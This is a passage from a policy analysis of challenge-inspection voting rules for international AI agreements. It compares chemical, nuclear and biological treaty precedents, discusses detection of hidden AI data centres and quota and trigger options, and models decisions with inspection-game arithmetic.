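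According to its annotations, the draft agreement models its challenge inspections on the chemical treaty, and they quote that treaty's right to request an inspection of any place in another member state. They don't mention the treaty's red-light filter or explain why the draft replaces it with a vote to approve. The drafters probably took the right from one organisation and the voting rules from another. The result differs greatly from the chemical model. On a council of 15, the chemical rule would protect a request if four members declined to vote against it, whereas the draft requires eight votes in favour.

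The stricter rule can be defended on the grounds that data centres hold military secrets, company secrets and private data, and that a government might refuse to join if it could be inspected with so little support. The annotations don't give this argument. They call challenge inspections critical because states will be tempted to cheat unless detection is a credible threat.

### A council of two

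The paper solves the counting problem but creates a larger one, because its council starts with only the United States and China, and every decision to act requires consensus. The United States could not inspect a building in China unless China agreed.

Barring the accused state from the decision wouldn't help when one of the council's two members accuses the other, because the accuser would then decide alone. The council could act against a third country, but only if both governments wanted to, so a country protected by either one would be fairly safe. The paper leaves open who else might join the council. If the consensus rule stayed, each new member would have a veto, and adding Britain, France and Russia would give the council the same five vetoes as the Security Council.

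Scher and colleagues defend this design on the grounds that the United States and China lead in AI, no agreement would work without them, and a small council can change the rules quickly. The web annotations had already mentioned a bilateral start as an alternative in which each side would give up less autonomy. As precedents, the paper cites the INF and START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's missile cuts directly. But those treaties allowed each side a set number of short-notice inspections a year at listed sites, without a vote by the other side, so they are better precedents for a quota than for a veto.

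The veto matters less at declared sites, where American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve any medium-sized training run in writing. The two countries would also interview researchers and use their own intelligence. The problem is hidden sites, which a state could detect from outside but still be unable to inspect.

The paper gives that state another option. Any member may take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to air strikes, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions should be a last resort, and the council reviews each one afterwards, but nobody has to approve them in advance. The United States would need China's consent to inspect a Chinese building but not to attack it. The council's review would also be weak, because any reprimand needs consensus, so the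 state that attacked could veto it.

The agreement's short deadlines are meant to persuade states to wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions. The veto works against this, because a government that expects its rival to block an inspection has little reason to wait, particularly if it thinks the rival is weeks away from finishing something dangerous.

The best defence of the veto is that China and the United States might both refuse to sign without one. China held out for a stricter voting rule on test-ban inspections, and the United States also has many secrets to protect. A veto could also provide some information. If China blocked an inspection of a particular warehouse, the United States would become more suspicious, and China would know that. But the veto would also have prevented the one procedure that could have shown the suspicion to be wrong.

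### One day to open the doors

Once the agency calls for an inspection, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours. The chemical treaty allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. The shorter deadline makes sense for equipment that can be moved by lorry, but it leaves little time to assemble a team and fly it in.

During those 24 hours, officials from a member state or the agency may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The web version doesn't specify which member state, so these officials could be the inspected state's own police. They may be the only officials there for the first few hours, because foreign officials are unlikely to be nearby when the inspection is called.

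The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. This protects the inspected state from spies and gives the requesting state some confidence that the team will look properly. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which works if governments object to names well before any dispute. If they can still object once an inspection is under way, an accused government could reject one name after another while its engineers empty the building. The clause also does not account for the draft's second route to an inspection, in which the council acts on the division's analysis and there is no requesting state to approve the inspectors.

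The draft has almost nothing on managed access. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty. But the draft doesn't specify whether the host may cover a rack of servers or close a room, or whether a host that does so must show by other means that it is hiding nothing illegal. The chemical treaty has rules on both. The web version leaves most details to unwritten annexes, and its authors say that they aren't experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

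### A limit that rarely binds

The agency could carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, or about one every 18 days. The annotations give no reason for choosing 20. The limit is far higher than the Vienna Document's three, so bad-faith requests would be less likely to use it up. An ally of the accused state also couldn't waste an inspection by acting alone, because the council must approve each one.

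However, the council that approves inspections can also change the limit. In the web version, a majority is enough for both, so a majority that wants a 21st inspection can raise the limit and then approve the inspection. In the paper, the United States and China can each block any inspection, so neither needs the limit for protection. The limit doesn't protect other countries much either, because the two governments can raise it whenever they agree.

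The limit might still have some political effect, because a member that had voted for 20 inspections might hesitate to raise the number publicly. The agency could also plan its staff around a known maximum. But to protect a country against a hostile majority, the draft would have to make changing the limit harder than approving an inspection, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote of the council.

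Neither version sets a penalty for an abusive request. Article XI mentions misuse of Protective Actions as a possible ground for complaint, but not misuse of inspections. The council may reprimand a state for violating the agreement, but Article X doesn't forbid unfounded requests. This gap matters less than it would under the chemical treaty, because a request must win a majority before it leads to an inspection. But a state could lose the vote and keep filing requests for the publicity, as it could under the test ban, and here it would face no penalty. The yearly limit wouldn't stop it, because only inspections count towards it.

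### Other proposals say less about who decides

Some proposals borrow the chemical treaty's challenge inspection without its rule for blocking one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. As under the chemical treaty, members could request challenge inspections, in this case of places suspected of exceeding the computing limit. The paper describes the treaty's inspections, declarations and sanctions but not the three-quarters vote or the 12-hour deadline. It offers no rule of its own for stopping an inspection and doesn't say what evidence a request would need. Readers could take this to mean that nobody can stop an inspection or that everyone must consent to it, and governments would react very differently to the two.

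Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the nuclear agency as the main model and largely avoids the problem of challenge inspections. The proposed International AI Agency would grow in five phases, none of which gives one state a right to accuse another. Trial inspections of data centres come last, with auditors checking, for instance, that nobody had tampered with monitoring features on the chips. States would have a strong reason to co-operate, because they could not import advanced chips without certified regulation. Starting with routine visits is sensible, since they provoke less resistance than accusations, but they would cover only the data centres that states have declared.

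AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University in Sweden, proposes an organisation modelled on the OPCW, with a monitoring network like that of the nuclear test ban treaty. Routine visits, requests from states and anomalies in the monitoring data could all lead to inspections. Anomalies would trigger inspections automatically, so verification wouldn't depend on one state being willing to accuse another. AMC Insights justifies this by arguing that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. This argument fits Syria better than it fits Iran in 2000.

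The proposal's list of triggers leaves unclear whether a council could stop an inspection started by an alarm. If a majority still had to approve each inspection, the suspected state's allies could block it in the council, and the alarm would only remove the need for an accuser.

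## How suspicion of a hidden AI data centre could trigger an inspection

A state might want an inspection because it suspects a rival of running an undeclared AI data centre, or of doing forbidden work at a declared one. Outsiders have some chance of noticing an undeclared centre because it still needs chips, power and cooling, but forbidden work at a declared centre gives them much less to notice.

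### Signs of an undeclared site

| Signal | What it can reveal | What else looks the same | Could a council see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Construction, cooling equipment, generators | Warehouses, factories, ordinary data centres | Yes, and members can buy their own |
| Heat | A building that stays equally warm day and night | Other industry that never stops | Yes, if the images are commercial |
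| Power use | A large load that hardly varies | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chemical plants | Only if the utility shares its records |
| Chip sales records | Chips that no declared site accounts for | Resellers, spare stock, goods in transit | Mostly, though sellers will want secrecy |
| Network traffic | Large transfers in or out | Any busy data centre | Seldom, if it comes from interception |
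| Whistleblowers | Location, purpose and people | An honest mistake or a grudge | Only at some risk to the informant |
| Other intelligence | Orders, plans and motives | Conversations that analysts misread | Seldom in full |

Satellite pictures are the easiest signal to share. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had located sites with an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, although the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent.

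Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Epoch AI reports that analysts relied partly on coloured streaks left by moving cooling fans in a satellite image to judge that one building there was running.

Epoch AI usually starts its searches for data centres from news reports, company announcements or permits, and a secret project would avoid all three. Satellite pictures are better for following construction than for finding a site without other leads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. They can't show the chips inside, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think the pictures are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

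Pictures are more persuasive when they contradict an official statement. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where the company xAI had permits for 15, a discrepancy that a council member could see without technical training.

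Power use is harder to interpret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. So do many cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137. An operator with its own generators would not appear in the utility's records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that a government could obtain grid data through espionage, but might be unwilling to show it to a council.

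Customs records may reveal that chips have gone missing. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in imports far beyond what a region's declared sites need. Such records are fairly easy to show to a council, but they identify the chips' buyer rather than their location, so a state might prove that 20,000 chips had disappeared without knowing which site to inspect.

Network traffic is probably the weakest signal. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, but only inside the building. Outsiders could see only occasional transfers, such as downloads of training data. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can stop even these by disconnecting the site from the internet.

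Unlike the other signals, people may reveal both where a site is and what it is for. A hidden centre needs builders, electricians and suppliers as well as AI researchers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project could be much smaller, particularly as AI takes over more of the engineering, but it would still need people to install the chips.

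Employees who report wrongdoing often face retaliation, as *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) notes. A detailed report could reveal its source to the accused government, which may have a seat on the council. Baker and colleagues suggest that states regularly send relevant employees to private meetings with the verifying body, so that attending one would not mark anyone as an informant. They also suggest paying rewards only after a report is independently confirmed, since money could encourage false reports.

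Much of the remaining evidence would come from governments' spies and intercepts. The agency proposed by Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on its members for intelligence, because no international body has had a spying service as large as it would need. The council would then have to decide how much weight to give evidence that only one state can check, a question that divided the test-ban negotiators.

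### How small a site can escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in a July 2026 study that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They think outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The first estimate depends mainly on cooling. Large sites need cooling equipment that would look out of place on a small building, while small ones can use the same equipment as a supermarket.

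| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: few buildings of this size have cooling towers |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals and hotels have them too |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings have similar ones |

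The study combines this reasoning with the results of an automated classifier. In the available sample, the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four buildings are weak evidence for where the detection limit lies. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

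The limit is also measured in power and cooling, so the amount of computing below it depends on the chips. At the Huawei site's ratio of computing to power, 10 megawatts would support about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists 946 megawatts and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by computing capacity, and at that ratio 10 megawatts would support about 11,800. As chips become more efficient, a building that just escapes notice will be able to do more computing.

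The second estimate, for concealed sites, is more a judgement than a measurement. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is ten times the top of their estimated range. To justify their lower estimate, they rely on the general difficulty of hiding a very large site, and they say that researchers have not studied concealment enough.

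A state could put a data centre underground or disguise it as a factory. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded that outsiders would be far more likely to notice an underwater site during building or servicing than in operation, and that a state would be more likely to cheat using sites on land.

These limits are a serious problem for the 2025 draft agreement, whose threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site outsiders could expect to spot. For most undeclared clusters, the evidence would have to come from sales records or people. The problem would be easier to manage if the agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, because hidden sites would have to use chips sold before tracking began.

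### Forbidden work at a declared site

At a declared site, the host has already disclosed the building, the chips and the electricity use, so detecting them is not evidence of a violation. Permitted and forbidden training can use the same machines and produce the same heat. Outsiders may not know who is using the machines, since AI companies often rent computing power under secret contracts.

Power readings can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Classifiers using more detailed readings from inside the site have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but only where operators co-operated. Researchers have not systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work.

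Even a perfect classifier would show only that the site was training a model, not whether the model was for forecasting weather or for something the agreement bans. Baker and colleagues therefore consider this method too coarse to enforce rules against particular kinds of AI development. They propose checking whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. If the chips use more power than the declared jobs need, or the jobs run suspiciously slowly, the site may also be doing undeclared work.

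A council could reasonably trust such readings if both sides had approved the sensors beforehand. But that requires the host's consent, and the method still has unsolved technical problems.

Otherwise the evidence has to come from people and money. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests interviewing researchers, watching for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and running sting operations in which agents invite researchers to join a fictitious secret project. Such evidence may justify a request for an inspection, but the accused state can easily dispute it, just as it could dispute similar evidence about a biological laboratory.

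Inspectors would also have to move quickly and understand what they found. An operator can delete code much faster than it can empty a building, so even the draft agreement's 24-hour deadline may be too long. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) points out that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that paid inspectors' usual salaries would struggle to hire people who could tell permitted work from forbidden work.

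### Letting an alarm start the inspection

Evidence of a hidden data centre is of little use if no government will act on it. The Uppsala proposal of June 2026, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, would let anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically. Its Global AI Monitoring Network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that operators volunteer.

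Besides states' reluctance to accuse a great power's ally, they cite 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. In these, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did. They argue that findings from neutral staff are harder to dismiss as political.

An automatic trigger might also spare governments from revealing their sources and let a flagged state treat the visit as routine, much as states treat complementary access by the International Atomic Energy Agency. But it would go well beyond the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, under which sensor data alone cannot start an inspection.

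### Who sets the alarm level

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work. Calibration would be difficult because hidden AI centres are presumably rare and even a good test will flag many innocent sites.

Suppose the network watches 1,000 large sites, of which 2 are hidden AI centres. A test flags 90 percent of hidden centres and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other sites. On average, it flags 1.8 hidden centres and about 20 other sites, so only about 8 percent of the flagged sites are hidden AI centres.

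Now suppose inspectors go only where a second, independent signal also flags the site. This signal also catches 90 percent of hidden centres, but it wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. On average, the number of false alarms falls from 20 to one, while the number of hidden centres flagged falls only from 1.8 to 1.62, so about 62 percent of the remaining flags are real.

| Test | Sites flagged, on average | Share that are real |
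|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 21.8 | 8 percent |
| Both signals, independent | 2.6 | 62 percent |
| Both signals, but half the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 11.6 | 14 percent |

The second signal is worse than the first at clearing innocent sites, but it accounts for most of the improvement. Requiring both signals also raises a hidden centre's chance of escaping detection from 10 to 19 percent.

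The last row shows how much depends on the signals being independent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite pictures and power records as independent. Analysts do collect them separately, but a cryptocurrency mine with large cooling units could look like an AI data centre in both. Chip export records would be a better second signal in that case, because most miners have no use for AI chips.

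The error rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power monitoring mistakes other activity for AI training. Until somebody measures this, governments that agreed to rely on power monitoring would not know how often it would raise an alarm.

Someone would also have to choose how sensitive the alarm should be. If a stricter setting of the first test caught 60 percent of hidden centres and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of other sites, it would flag about three sites, and 38 percent of those flagged would be real. But it would miss 40 percent of hidden centres. A country with thousands of data centres and factories would have reason to prefer this setting, while one that feared a rival's secret project might want the more sensitive one.

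Setting the alarm's trigger level in advance is fairer than voting on each accusation, because governments don't yet know which sites the alarm will flag. That advantage disappears if a majority of the council can raise the level after an alarm has gone off, since that vote would in effect decide whether the inspection goes ahead.

### False trails and missing data

A government that understood the alarm could try to avoid it by generating its own power or spreading the work over several small sites. It could also build cryptocurrency mines as decoys, which would be legal and might make money. In the example, 20 new mines that all set off the first test would nearly double the number of flagged sites, to about 42, and cut the share that are hidden AI data centres to about 4 percent. If the agreement kept the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in one country, inspecting the decoys could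 use up the allowance.

A rival could create false alarms too. It might buy chips through front companies in the target country and then move them elsewhere, so that export records show an unexplained surge. Unlike a formal request, this tactic would let the rival harass the target anonymously, and the agency could struggle to decide whom to penalise.

The alarm would also depend on data that interested parties control. The suspected state's own utilities supply the grid records. The people running a secret project will not volunteer readings, and Ansari notes that cloud companies' records leave out computers that organisations run for themselves. Chip records are harder for the suspected state to alter, because a handful of companies make almost all advanced AI chips. But the governments that regulate those companies could omit or delay inconvenient entries, and China would have little reason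 to trust records that came mainly from the United States and its partners.

The monitoring network could compare several sources and let every member examine the raw data. This would expose some tampering, but it would also show a cheating state what the network can detect. An agreement could treat missing data as an anomaly so that a state couldn't avoid inspection by switching off its meters, but then a storm that knocked out part of the grid might also count as an anomaly.

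## The same request under each rule, and the options for AI agreements

Suppose a government has satellite pictures of a suspicious building abroad and one informant's account. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it could probably get inspectors inside within about a week, unless 31 council members objected on the first day. Under the test ban, it would have to leave the informant's account out of its request and win 30 votes in four days. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, it would have to go to the UN Security Council, where an accused permanent member could veto the complaint.

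| System | Who starts it | Evidence required | Votes needed | Deadline or limit | Penalty for abuse | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | A stated concern and "all appropriate information" | 31 of 41 to stop it | 12 hours to object | Perhaps some of the cost | No requests since 1997 |
| Nuclear test ban | Any member | Monitoring data, national technical means or both | 30 of 51 to approve it | Vote within four days | Costs, or loss of rights for a period | Not in force |
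| 2001 biological protocol, suspect facility | Any member | More than press reports | Majority of votes cast to approve it | 84 hours on site | Loss of rights | Never adopted |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VI | Any member | All possible evidence | Nine of 15 and no veto | None | None | One complaint, rejected in 2022 |
| Vienna Document | Any other member | None | None | Three a year in each state | None | Regular until 2020 |
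| Moscow Mechanism, harshest form | Ten states together | Belief in a particularly serious threat | None | First Ukraine report took 40 days | None | 17 uses of all forms by January 2026 |
| IAEA complementary access | Agency staff | A check, or a question about a declaration | None | 24 hours' notice, sometimes two | Not applicable | 472 visits in 2017–2019 |
| IAEA special inspection | Agency staff | Information "not adequate" | Board approval, in practice | Consultation first | Not applicable | Two, in 1992 and 1993 |
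| 2025 AI draft agreement | A member or the council | "Credible information" | Majority of 15, or both the US and China | Entry within 24 hours, 20 a year | None | Proposal only |

The two most used procedures, Vienna Document inspections and complementary access, require neither a vote nor an accusation. Challenge inspections and special inspections do involve accusing a state, and they have almost never been used, even though challenge inspections under the chemical treaty are nearly impossible to stop. The Moscow Mechanism is an exception because states use it to accuse each other fairly often, but its experts can write their report without entering the country.

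### Four votes in The Hague

No council has ever voted on a challenge inspection, but between 2016 and 2020 the chemical weapons council voted on four proposals similar enough to apply the rules to.

The closest match is from 11 November 2016, when the council ordered inspections of two Syrian research centres, Barzah and Jamrayah, twice a year. The decision, published by the OPCW (2016), gave inspectors "full and unfettered access" to every room, which is more access than a challenge inspection would give. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Eighty-Third Session of the Executive Council* (2016), 28 members voted for it, four voted against and nine abstained. Passing it required two thirds of the council's 41 members, so 28 votes was the minimum.

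In April 2017 Russia and Iran called for a new investigation of the attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The National reports that under their draft, investigators would also have visited the Shayrat airbase to check allegations that chemical weapons were stored there. The OPCW's *Report of the Fifty-Fourth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2017) records six votes in favour of the draft, 21 against and 13 abstentions.

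On 4 April 2018 Russia proposed investigating the Salisbury poisoning jointly with Britain. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW* lists six votes in favour, 15 against, 17 abstentions, two absences and one member not entitled to vote. The figures cover all 41 members and match a Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2018) that 38 were present and eligible to vote.

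On 9 July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council set Syria a deadline to declare its remaining weapons. The OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) lists 29 members in favour, three against (China, Iran and Russia) and nine abstaining.

The next table treats each proposal as an inspection request. The test ban's 30 of 51 votes becomes 25 on a council of 41.

| Rule | 2016: 28 to 4 | 2017: 6 to 21 | 2018: 6 to 15 | 2020: 29 to 3 |
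|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, 31 against to stop it | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Red light, 21 against to stop it | Goes ahead | Stopped | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Green light, majority of votes cast | Goes ahead | Stopped | Stopped | Goes ahead |
| Green light, 25 in favour | Goes ahead | Stopped | Stopped | Goes ahead |
| Green light, 28 in favour | Goes ahead | Stopped | Stopped | Goes ahead |

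Russia's Salisbury proposal would have survived the chemical treaty's red-light rule, because only 15 members opposed it and stopping it would have taken 31. It would have failed under any of the green-light rules. The 2020 decision would have passed under every rule.

The 2016 result depended on the vote of Spain, which had put forward the draft. In a challenge inspection, the council must bar the requesting state from voting. If that rule had applied to Spain in 2016, the proposal would have fallen one vote short of 28.

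The 2017 proposal shows a kind of abuse that has little to do with spying. The OPCW was already investigating the attack, and OSW (2017), a Polish research institute, read the motion for a separate expert mission as an attempt to block that work. Russia's ambassador disagreed, describing the proposal in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2017) as a call for a full investigation to start immediately. If critics were right about the motive, managed access would have been no protection, since Syria would presumably have been willing to show inspectors an airbase with no incriminating evidence on view.

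Russia could have requested a challenge inspection of Shayrat, and the 21 governments that opposed its draft would have been too few to block it. Instead it chose a procedure that required 28 votes, and it got six. Perhaps it wanted a team other than the OPCW's own inspectors, or cared more about having the argument than about getting an inspection.

### Why these votes are an imperfect guide

A government that disliked Russia's Salisbury proposal could abstain and still help defeat it. Under a red light, abstaining would have let Russia's inspection go ahead, so some of the 17 abstainers might have voted against it. But almost all of them would have had to do so to stop it. With Britain and Russia both barred from voting, 14 opponents would have remained, and they would have needed 17 more votes from the 17 abstainers and the two absent members.

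Some governments seem to abstain out of habit. Bangladesh, India, Kenya and Pakistan abstained in 2016, 2017 and 2020, whether the proposal came from Russia or from its opponents. They would probably be reluctant to vote either for or against any inspection.

Members also had much more time than the 12 hours they would have for a challenge inspection. In 2016 the council suspended its session for four weeks while governments revised and withdrew drafts. In 12 hours, fewer ambassadors would get instructions, which would help a requesting state under a red-light rule and hurt it under a green-light rule.

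States usually put a draft to a vote only once they have the majority, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), a memo from an American think tank that wants Western governments to organise more votes. The successful proposals of 2016 and 2020 are therefore weak evidence of how a request would fare without weeks of lobbying behind it. By 2020 the OPCW's own investigators had also blamed Syria for attacks, whereas a state normally requests an inspection because nobody has established the facts yet.

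### What a spying request could gain

Britain held practice inspections at its own government sites largely to learn how to protect secrets. Tucker reports that one lesson was that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if staff prepare it carefully.

At an AI data centre, what a spy could learn depends on what inspectors have to check. To confirm that an undeclared building holds thousands of AI chips, inspectors need to see the racks, read some serial numbers and look at the power supply. That shows how much computing a state has, which is sensitive, but it doesn't show how anyone trains a model. To find out whether a declared centre is doing forbidden training, inspectors may have to read code and logs. Shrouding equipment is little use there, because the same files may contain both the evidence and the secret.

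Belfield suggests limiting the exposure by letting inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. That should reassure companies somewhat. Belfield also recalls that the American drug industry lobbied against the biological protocol in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets, and AI companies would have at least as much to lose.

Like the chemical treaty's rule on costs, fines would deter poor governments but not the rich ones that are best able to spy.

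A state that never expects to request another inspection loses nothing if the council suspends its right to do so. Losing its vote would matter more, but that penalty is remote under the chemical treaty. According to The Trench, a specialist blog, members first used the treaty's article on sanctions in 2021, its 24th year, against Syria for possessing and using chemical weapons. A government that files one dubious request has little reason to fear the same treatment.

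The penalties are therefore weak, but so is the temptation, at least where inspectors only have to establish that a hidden site exists.

### Would an easier vote bring more requests?

Game theorists have studied a simple version of this problem, the basic inspection game, in which one player decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. Neither can settle on a fixed plan. If inspection were certain, the first player wouldn't cheat, so the second would have no reason to pay for inspections, but without inspections the first would cheat again. Each player therefore chooses at random, with odds that make the other's two options equally good on average.

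*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that if an inspection costs *k* and catching a cheat is worth *r*, the inspector breaks even when the chance of cheating is *k*/*r*. With a cost of 2 and a reward of 10, the other player cheats 20 percent of the time. Doubling the cost to 4 raises this to 40 percent.

The harm a state risks by requesting an inspection is mostly political. It may expose a source, anger a trading partner or prompt a request in return. The council's filter changes the expected reward, because the state gains only if its request gets through and the inspectors find proof. In the first section's example, a request had a 30 percent chance of success under the green light and a 47.5 percent chance under the red light. The table applies both chances to a reward of 10 and assumes the state suffers the political harm even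 if the council stops its request.

| Political cost of a request | Cheating under the green light | Cheating under the red light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 percent | 21 percent |
| 2 | 67 percent | 42 percent |
| 6 | No limit | No limit |

In the last row, a state would expect a request to do it more harm than good, even if it were certain that its rival was cheating. It therefore never requests an inspection, the rival knows this, and the voting rule makes no difference. The chemical treaty looks worryingly similar, since it has gone 29 years without a request.

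Winning a vote, or even proving a breach, may also be worth less than it seems if the guilty state can ignore the result. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that three months after the council's vote of July 2020, Syria had made no progress on any of the council's demands.

In theory, a heavier punishment for cheating in this game leads to fewer inspections but leaves the rate of cheating unchanged, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes as the "paradox of penalties". The paper also reports that in laboratory experiments, people do inspect less when punishments rise, but offenders respond to the punishment more than the theory predicts, so heavier punishment may still reduce cheating. A penalty for abusive requests raises the cost of making a request. If an honest state with a political cost of 2 sees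 a 10 percent risk of a wrongful penalty that would cost it 10, its total cost rises to 3. Under the red light, cheating then rises from 42 to 63 percent.

A state might also wait for another to make the accusation, since every member sees the inspection report. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) models this with several identical players who decide at the same moment whether to pay for an inspection. If each would inspect half the time when alone, the model's formula gives each of ten players with fully shared findings only about a 14 percent chance of inspecting, but a 77 percent chance that at least one does. Waiting for others can therefore explain why a particular government holds back, but it doesn't explain well why no government has requested an inspection in nearly three decades.

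*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival powers. In its main example, complying is worth 2.5 to a country, advancing in secret without the rival responding is worth 3.2, and being caught and ending up in a race is worth 1. A country then complies if its chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent. Gan chose these values for illustration, but the result suggests that inspections can deter cheating without catching nearly every violator.

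Even a 32 percent chance of detection is hard to reach if governments won't request inspections. Suppose a rival government notices 80 percent of violations and always requests an inspection when it is suspicious, and inspectors find proof half the time. The chance of detection is 38 percent under the red light but only 24 percent, which is too low, under the green light that stops 40 percent of requests. If the government requests an inspection only half the time it is suspicious, the chance under the red light falls to 19 percent. It would have to make a request about 84 percent of the time for the agreement to hold under the red light.

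An easier vote is therefore worth having mostly in an agreement that also makes requests easier to make and more routine. Disuse seems a bigger danger than abuse for inspections of hidden sites, but abuse deserves more weight when inspectors need to read a company's code.

### Options for an agreement with many members

**A red light** is the best protection for a request that is right but unpopular, but it protects retaliatory requests equally well. On a council of 15, most large countries have the four friendly votes they would need to keep their requests from being blocked, so a three-quarters red light is close to having no vote. Negotiators should probably admit this and put their effort into managed access.

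**A green light** has advantages that the arithmetic doesn't show. Governments with secrets to protect may refuse to join without one. A majority vote also puts more pressure on the inspected state, as the strong access terms of 2016 suggest. But inspectors entered Barzah only 106 days after that vote, and the outcome depended on which states held council seats at the time. *Governing dual-use technologies* notes that Russia later lost its own seat. One seat hardly matters under a red light, but in 2016 one more abstention would have defeated the proposal. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies counts 27 member states that often vote with Russia and 38 that often abstain. On a council that mirrored the membership, these states would have about 14 of the 41 seats, just enough to block a two-thirds vote if they all withheld their support.

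**Different votes for different evidence** would reward states for using data that everyone can check. But as with Australia's proposal for the test ban, a state could qualify for the easier vote by adding one weak sensor reading to a secret file. Varying the vote by what inspectors want to see would make more sense. A red-light vote could cover entry to an undeclared building to count chips, and a green-light vote could cover access to code and training data. But an operator could delete files while the council held the second vote, so the host would have to preserve its records from the start.

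**A quota** limits harassment, and if each member could demand a set number of inspections a year, doing so would look less like an accusation. Members would also have to decide, as the Vienna Document's members did, whether to cap the total number of inspections each state must accept. A cap lets the host's friends use up the places, but without one an unpopular state could face dozens of inspections. Reserving part of the total for requests that several states support would help.

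**Co-sponsors** share the blame if the inspection they request finds nothing. Governments seem willing to sign accusations together, since 40 delegations sponsored the draft on Syria in 2020. The number required is hard to choose. Ten is a demanding threshold among the OSCE's 57 members, but it would not have stopped Russia at the OPCW, which has 193 members. Russia presented a joint statement there in 2020 for 19 countries, including itself. The same proportion of the OPCW's members would be 34 states, a threshold that the 40 sponsors of the Syria draft would have met but Russia's group would not. But signing a statement is easier than demanding an inspection, and none of the 40 requested one. Under a green light, the agreement would also have to let co-sponsors vote, or a request with many co-sponsors would lose the votes it needs to pass.

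**A staff or automatic trigger** addresses governments' reluctance to accuse each other. A modest precedent is an American-Soviet treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which authorised inspections when an explosion came close enough to the permitted size, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). An AI agreement could likewise send inspectors to any declared training run that came within, say, 10 percent of the limit, without anyone having to suspect a violation.

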